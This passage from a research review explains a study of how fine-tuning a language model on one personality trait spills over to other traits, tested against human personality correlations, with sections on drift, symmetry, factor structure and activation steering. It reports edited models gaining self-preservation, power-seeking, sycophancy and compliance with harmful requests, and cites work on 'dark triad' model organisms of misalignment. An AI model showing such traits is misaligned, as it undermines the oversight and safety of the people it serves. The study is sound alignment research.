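- Supervised fine-tuning: the model trains on 50 such answers, most of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote.
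- Reinforcement learning: the model writes its own answers, a second model scores how strongly each one shows the trait, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This lasted at most 15 rounds of 80 answers.

The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The researchers applied all four methods only to Qwen3.5-9B. For seven traits, they also fine-tuned each model towards the low end.

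They dropped 24 of the 240 attempts to raise a trait because that trait hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning failed to raise neuroticism in any model and raised agreeableness only in the base model, perhaps because the two assistants were already about as agreeable as the test can measure. The fine-tuning results therefore provide little evidence about the effects of editing either of these Big Five traits.

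### Judging answers and scoring spillover

Each trait has at least 100 test questions, which the model answers in its own words. The judge, GPT-5.6-luna, first decides whether an answer gives any evidence about the trait. If it does, the judge scores the trait from 0 to 100. The models don't rate statements about themselves, so a habit of agreeing with statements can't produce the spillover.

The judge could still be biased. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, rescored 1,200 answers, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of .92 overall and at least .69 for every trait. But two language models may share a bias, and the researchers compared the scores with human judgement only in spot checks.

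Questions and answers that involve more than one trait are another source of false spillover. Hunter and colleagues scored every reference answer on all the traits, removed only the questions that exceeded a threshold on more than one unintended trait, and had a model write replacements, so some overlap remains. They acknowledge that their training data never show one trait alone, so they can't cleanly separate spillover caused by the model from spillover caused by the examples.

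The spillover from trait $A$ to trait $B$ is the change in $B$ after an edit that targets $A$:

$$S(A \to B) = \frac{\bar L_B^{\,\text{after}} - \bar L_B^{\,\text{before}}}{\sigma_B}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad q = \frac{s+0.5}{101}$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score for one answer, and bars denote averages over the test questions. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, where scores have little room left to move. A rise from 50 to 60 adds 0.40 to $L$, while a rise from 89 to 99 adds 2.14. Dividing by $\sigma_B$, the standard deviation of $L$ across single answers, puts all the traits in comparable units. If $\sigma_B$ is 2, the two rises become 0.20 and 1.07.

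The untargeted traits changed about a quarter as much as the targeted one (median ratio .27), and they changed more when the edit was stronger.

### How human correlations became a forecast

The human forecast started from a written list that matched the models' traits to human ones. For example, it matched claiming superintelligence to people's tendency to overrate their own intelligence. The list also gave pairs of traits that should correlate positively or negatively, sorted into three tiers by the strength of the human evidence. The top tier is for correlations stronger than .4, such as the one of about −.40 between honesty-humility and narcissism.

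The list covers 27 pairs, one of them twice, out of 276 possible pairs. To fill in the rest, Claude Opus 5.5 gave each trait loadings on six factors, among them a dark factor, rule-following and empathy. Claude chose these loadings by hand instead of estimating them from data. The forecast for each pair was

$$\hat S(A \to B) = 0.8 \, \cos(\ell_A, \ell_B) \, r_A \, r_B$$

where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the two traits' loadings, and $r$ is a weight below 1 for traits without a good human counterpart. Suppose that one trait loads .9 on the dark factor and .3 on self-enhancement, and another loads −.8 on the dark factor and .4 on empathy. The cosine is −.85, so raising the first should lower the second by .68. If the second trait has a weight of .5, the forecast is −.34.

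Claude could read the test questions and scoring rules but not the results, so this is a real prediction, though not a pure test of human data. The human evidence is also patchier than the tiers suggest. Two of the eight pairs in the top tier cite correlations of only .30 to .40, and some entries cite an argument instead of a correlation. If the forecast fails for a pair, the model may not be human-like, the traits may be poorly matched, or Claude may have chosen bad loadings.

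### The human forecast and its rivals

Hunter and colleagues compared the forecast with several others. All the values here are rank correlations with the spillover from supervised fine-tuning:

| Forecast based on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | .71 |
| System prompts on the same model | .58 |
| The average effect of the other edits (drift) | .58 |
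| Reinforcement learning on the same model | .42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, free to use any approach | about .35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | .34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, using human correlations | .32 |
| The model's own predictions | about .24 |
| The reverse edit (symmetry) | .18 |

The human forecast did about equally well on all three models (.32 to .35). It reached .41 on the top-tier pairs, but that figure comes from 58 measurements. Even if those were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about .17 to .60, so the forecast may be no more accurate where the human evidence is strongest.

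Hunter and colleagues say that the forecast captures roughly half of the predictable signal, because the three models' spillover patterns correlate at only .69. That estimate seems too high. If each model's spillover combines a part common to all three models with a part unique to that model, a correlation of .69 means that the common part makes up 69% of the variance. A perfect forecast of the common part would then correlate with each model at √.69, or .83. The human forecast correlates at .32, so it accounts for 10% of the variance, or about 15% of the common part.

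Telling Claude to use human psychology also didn't improve its forecasts. Its free forecasts reached about .35, but repeated runs of one free condition ranged from .29 to .35, so the difference between .35 and .32 is within the variation between runs. Human correlations may add nothing useful to what Claude would guess anyway, or Claude may already use them when it guesses, since it learned from the same kind of text about people.

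The forecast from the other models, at .71, has an advantage over the human forecast. All three models were trained on the same 50 answers per trait and tested on the same questions, so any quirk in those answers would show up in all of them. This forecast also requires a fine-tuning run for each trait. The system prompt is more practical for a developer because it needs no training and still reached .58. Examples in the prompt were less dependable, reaching .67 for the base version of Qwen but only .16 for the assistant version.

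Fine-tuned models also resemble one another in how a single trait spreads to new topics. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* used the relationship between unsafe answers on familiar and unfamiliar topics in four models to predict how often a fifth gave unsafe answers on unfamiliar topics. The median R² was .67 for unsafe advice and .94 for sycophancy. A rank correlation of .71 corresponds to an R² of about .50, so it seems harder to predict which other traits will change, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

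Asking a model about itself worked worse than studying other models. Hunter and colleagues asked each model whether fine-tuning on one trait would raise, lower or not change another. They tried a direct question, a prompt about the persona-selection account, and a prompt that included five training examples. The models' predictions correlated with actual spillover at .23 to .25. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found a similar gap for ordinary behaviour without training. Models that had seen the exact test questions predicted their own behaviour at .24 on average, whereas the average behaviour of other models predicted it at .53. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave .28, so their answers about themselves contained little specific to them.

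### Changes that do not depend on the edited trait

The drift forecast ignores which trait the developer edits. Suppose editing honesty, narcissism and risk-taking changes how much a model cares about the user by −0.8, −1.2 and −1.0, respectively. The forecast for any fourth edit is then the average, −1.0. The forecast's rank correlation of .58 with the actual spillover means that about a third of the variance in spillover ranks depends only on which trait is measured.

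Drift could be an effect of fine-tuning in general. To check, Hunter and colleagues trained three copies of each model on data that resembled the other training sets but targeted no trait. For Qwen3.5-9B, three of the changes were:

| | Average of targeted edits | Neutral data |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be sentient | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complies with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Cares about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

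The neutral data moved each trait in the same direction but only a fifth to a third as far. Across all traits and models, the two kinds of change correlated at .46. So most of the drift probably comes from something the targeted training sets share. For instance, several of the 24 traits are unpleasant, and one model wrote most of the answers.

The model that writes the training answers does affect the results. In an earlier round, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on neutral answers from three different models and compared the changes in Llama with how each of those models differed from it. The correlation was .90 when Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, .71 for GPT-4.1 mini and .38 for Nemotron, which was no better than chance. Some of what looks like one trait spilling over into another may therefore be Llama becoming more like the model that wrote the answers.

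Qwen3.5-9B also drifted towards its own base version. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at .88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant. Part of that correlation arises because both quantities subtract the assistant's starting score, but it was still .72 after the researchers controlled for the starting level. They suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of what post-training added. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result on a larger scale. As Qwen3-8B was trained on 300,000 science questions and answers, its behaviour moved steadily further from the original. This result covers how much the behaviour changed, not which traits changed.

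One remedy is to compare every edited model with one that received a neutral edit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by comparing each model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice with a copy that had the same amount of training on correct advice. Hunter and colleagues compared their edited models with the unedited one, so the spillover they measured includes any changes that fine-tuning would cause regardless of the trait being edited.

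This puts the human forecast at a disadvantage. It predicts changes of opposite sign for edits towards the low and high ends of a trait, so it can't represent a change that both produce, and all of the drift counts as error. If the researchers had first subtracted the average change in each trait, the human correlations might have predicted the remaining changes better. Combining drift with the human correlations might also work better than using either alone.

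### Where the human forecast failed

The forecast was least accurate for traits without a clear human counterpart. It correlated at .49 to .71 with spillover onto narcissism, power-seeking, compliance with harmful requests and claims of superintelligence, and at −.14 with spillover onto self-preservation.

Where the forecast predicted a sizeable effect, the median observed effect was only 63% as large. The predicted sizes depend on Claude's loadings and the factor of 0.8, so this comparison can't show whether the selection account or the factor account of an edit gets the sizes right. The forecast also missed some very large effects. For example, training a model to sound certain lowered its agreeableness by 2.2 on average, but the forecast was for almost no change.

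The prediction failed most clearly for cooperation. In people, cooperative behaviour goes with kindness. In the models, fine-tuning for cooperation lowered both agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52, raised punitiveness by 0.62, and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. The prediction had the wrong sign for all four, and across all the traits its correlation with the effects of cooperation training was −.44.

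Drift may account for part of this. The average edit to Qwen3.5-9B also lowered its care for the user by 0.99 and raised its compliance with harmful requests by 0.56. Cooperation training doesn't stand out much on these two traits, though its figures are averages over three models and so aren't directly comparable. A developer would get the same unwelcome result whether or not drift was the cause. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety evaluations after any fine-tuning, and they list other harmless-looking edits that had side effects in all three models. The largest side effect came from training a model to claim sentience, which raised self-preservation by 1.10.

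Some effects went in only one direction. Training for honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly the forecast of 0.60. Training for narcissism was forecast to lower honesty-humility by the same amount, but lowered it by only 0.08. Similarly, raising spitefulness also raised punitiveness (+0.65) and power-seeking (+0.43), but raising narcissism, power-seeking or the urge to acquire resources hardly affected spitefulness.

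These results complicate a more optimistic one from Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on questionnaire items about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, sometimes as few as 36, and report that the models' behaviour came to mirror the antisocial profiles they had measured in 318 people. In Hunter and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning a model to be spiteful also changed its other traits roughly as human data predict (a correlation of .63 with the forecast). But the forecast failed for the effect of training other traits on spitefulness (a correlation of −.26). An experiment that trains a model on dark traits and then looks for bad behaviour can't detect this asymmetry.

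### Symmetry under the two kinds of training

Hunter and colleagues also tested symmetry across all pairs. To forecast how raising $A$ affects $B$, they used the measured effect of raising $B$ on $A$. Where that effect was negative and they had an edit that lowered $B$, they instead used the effect of that edit on $A$, with its sign reversed. They left out cases where a trait near the end of its scale had barely moved. The forecast correlated with the actual spillover at .18 for supervised fine-tuning and at .56 for reinforcement learning.

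Drift makes spillover asymmetric. Suppose that raising kindness and raising diligence each add 0.3 to the other trait, but that any fine-tuning also lowers kindness by 0.5. Training for kindness then raises diligence by 0.3, while training for diligence lowers kindness by 0.2. However, drift is unlikely to explain all of the asymmetry. It accounts for about a third of the variance in fine-tuning spillover, so if the other two thirds were perfectly symmetric, the symmetry forecast would reach roughly .66. Noise would lower this figure, since the researchers trained each combination of trait, method and model only once, but the .71 agreement between models shows that much of the spillover is repeatable.

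Another likely cause of the asymmetry is the training answers. Fine-tuning on 50 answers that Claude wrote to show spite also teaches whatever else those answers have in common, which differs from what the power-seeking answers have in common. This effect is weaker in reinforcement learning because the model writes its own answers, though the judge's scoring rules could introduce quirks of their own. Nobody has tested this explanation.

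If the selection account is right, spillover should be roughly symmetric. The reinforcement learning results fit that prediction better than the fine-tuning results do, the opposite of what one would expect if rewards pull a model away from human-like characters. But 15 rounds is far less reinforcement learning than developers use for a product. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the Persona Selection Model of Marks and colleagues is right about the direction but far from complete, because it doesn't explain why spillover depends on the method.

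### Three factors across the edited copies

Hunter and colleagues also treated the edited copies as respondents and factor-analysed their behaviour, using 73 to 89 copies of each model and the 19 traits that correspond best to human ones. They first subtracted each method's average spillover, which removes drift. After a varimax rotation, they kept three factors:

| Factor | Traits with the largest loadings |
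|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism (.86), claiming superintelligence (.85), risk-taking (.83), power-seeking (.81), sycophancy (.73) |
| 2 | Agreeableness (.88), caring about the user (.83), punitiveness (−.68), caring about animals (.59), spitefulness (−.44), neuroticism (−.43) |
| 3 | Honesty-humility (.92), cooperation (.78), rule-based ethics (.75) |

Each factor matched the average of the other two models' factors with a congruence of at least .92. In shuffled data, congruence was below .58 in 95% of cases. Parallel analysis supported three factors for both versions of Qwen and four for Nemotron. With only the 14 to 18 copies per model that supervised fine-tuning had pushed upwards, it supported only one or two factors.

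The .92 measures how similar the three models are to each other. No human sample has taken these tests, so the models' congruence with people can't be calculated. The three models had the same target traits, much of the same training data and the same judge, and two of them share their pretraining, so some of the similarity between their factors must come from the design.

The factors only partly resemble human traits. The second looks a lot like agreeableness, which is also linked to low neuroticism in people. The third resembles honesty-humility with some rule-following. In people, honesty-humility and narcissism are close to opposites, but here they load most strongly on different factors, which varimax keeps uncorrelated. Smaller loadings could still connect the two traits. Sycophancy groups with grandiosity and power-seeking instead of agreeableness. This makes some sense if flattery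 is a way to gain influence, but most people would not guess it about a chatbot that flatters its users.

In Zierahn and colleagues' pool of 244 unedited models, four of the Big Five traits were nearly indistinguishable. Among these copies, which were deliberately given different traits, at least three dimensions of behaviour appear. We would expect this if unedited models are too similar for their traits to separate. But the researchers chose which traits to vary, and varimax tends to divide a general good-versus-bad factor among several narrower ones, so the result doesn't rule out such a factor.

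### Do opposite traits point in opposite directions?

Hunter and colleagues also looked for the same structure in the activations of an earlier set of 24 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base. For each copy, they averaged the activations at layer 31 over 50 neutral prompts and subtracted the original model's average. The difference gives the direction in which fine-tuning shifted the activations.

Directions for opposite traits, such as caring and greed, should point opposite ways, but all 276 pairs of directions had a positive cosine, between .09 and .84. Much of this is because the directions share a large component, which made up about half of each one's length. For example, the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of .8, but subtracting their common part, (3, 0), leaves exact opposites. After the researchers removed the common component, the traits that should be opposites were still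 no more opposed than random pairs (p = .68). Of the six behavioural factors from that earlier round, only empathy also appeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

Geng and colleagues, by contrast, found that directions from role-play match human impressions of characters well. The two results are compatible. Geng and colleagues had the model act out both ends of a trait and subtracted one from the other, which cancels anything the two performances share. Hunter and colleagues measured how training changed a model's response to neutral prompts, where a trait such as greed may hardly show. A model could represent greed and caring as opposites even if fine-tuning doesn't move it along that dimension.

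### Steering the Big Five directly

Adding a signal to a model's activations is a more direct way to edit one trait. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) did this for the Big Five in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*. They built a direction for each trait much as Geng and colleagues did, but from written statements instead of role-play, and added it to the activations while the model wrote. They raised its strength in ten steps and scored the model's short answers to everyday situations on all five traits. They then checked whether steering either trait of a pair up or down moved the other as the Stability and Plasticity groupings predict.

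| Pair | Human correlation | Models with the human pattern, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | .43 | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | −.36 | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | .43 | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | −.43 | 1 |

In total, 24 of 52 cases (46%) matched, and no model matched on all four pairs. The number expected by chance is hard to estimate because a pair matches only if up to four separate correlations all have the right sign. With four correlations, about 6% of pairs would match if the signs were independent coin tosses, and half would if the four signs always agreed with each other.

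Three of the human correlations are equally strong, at .43 in absolute value, but the number of models that reproduced them ranged from ten to one. The count for neuroticism and conscientiousness is a little low because some models had no usable measurements for that pair. From the human data, a developer would have equal reason to expect a kinder model or a calmer model to become more diligent, but the predicted direction would usually have been right for the kinder model and not for the calmer one.
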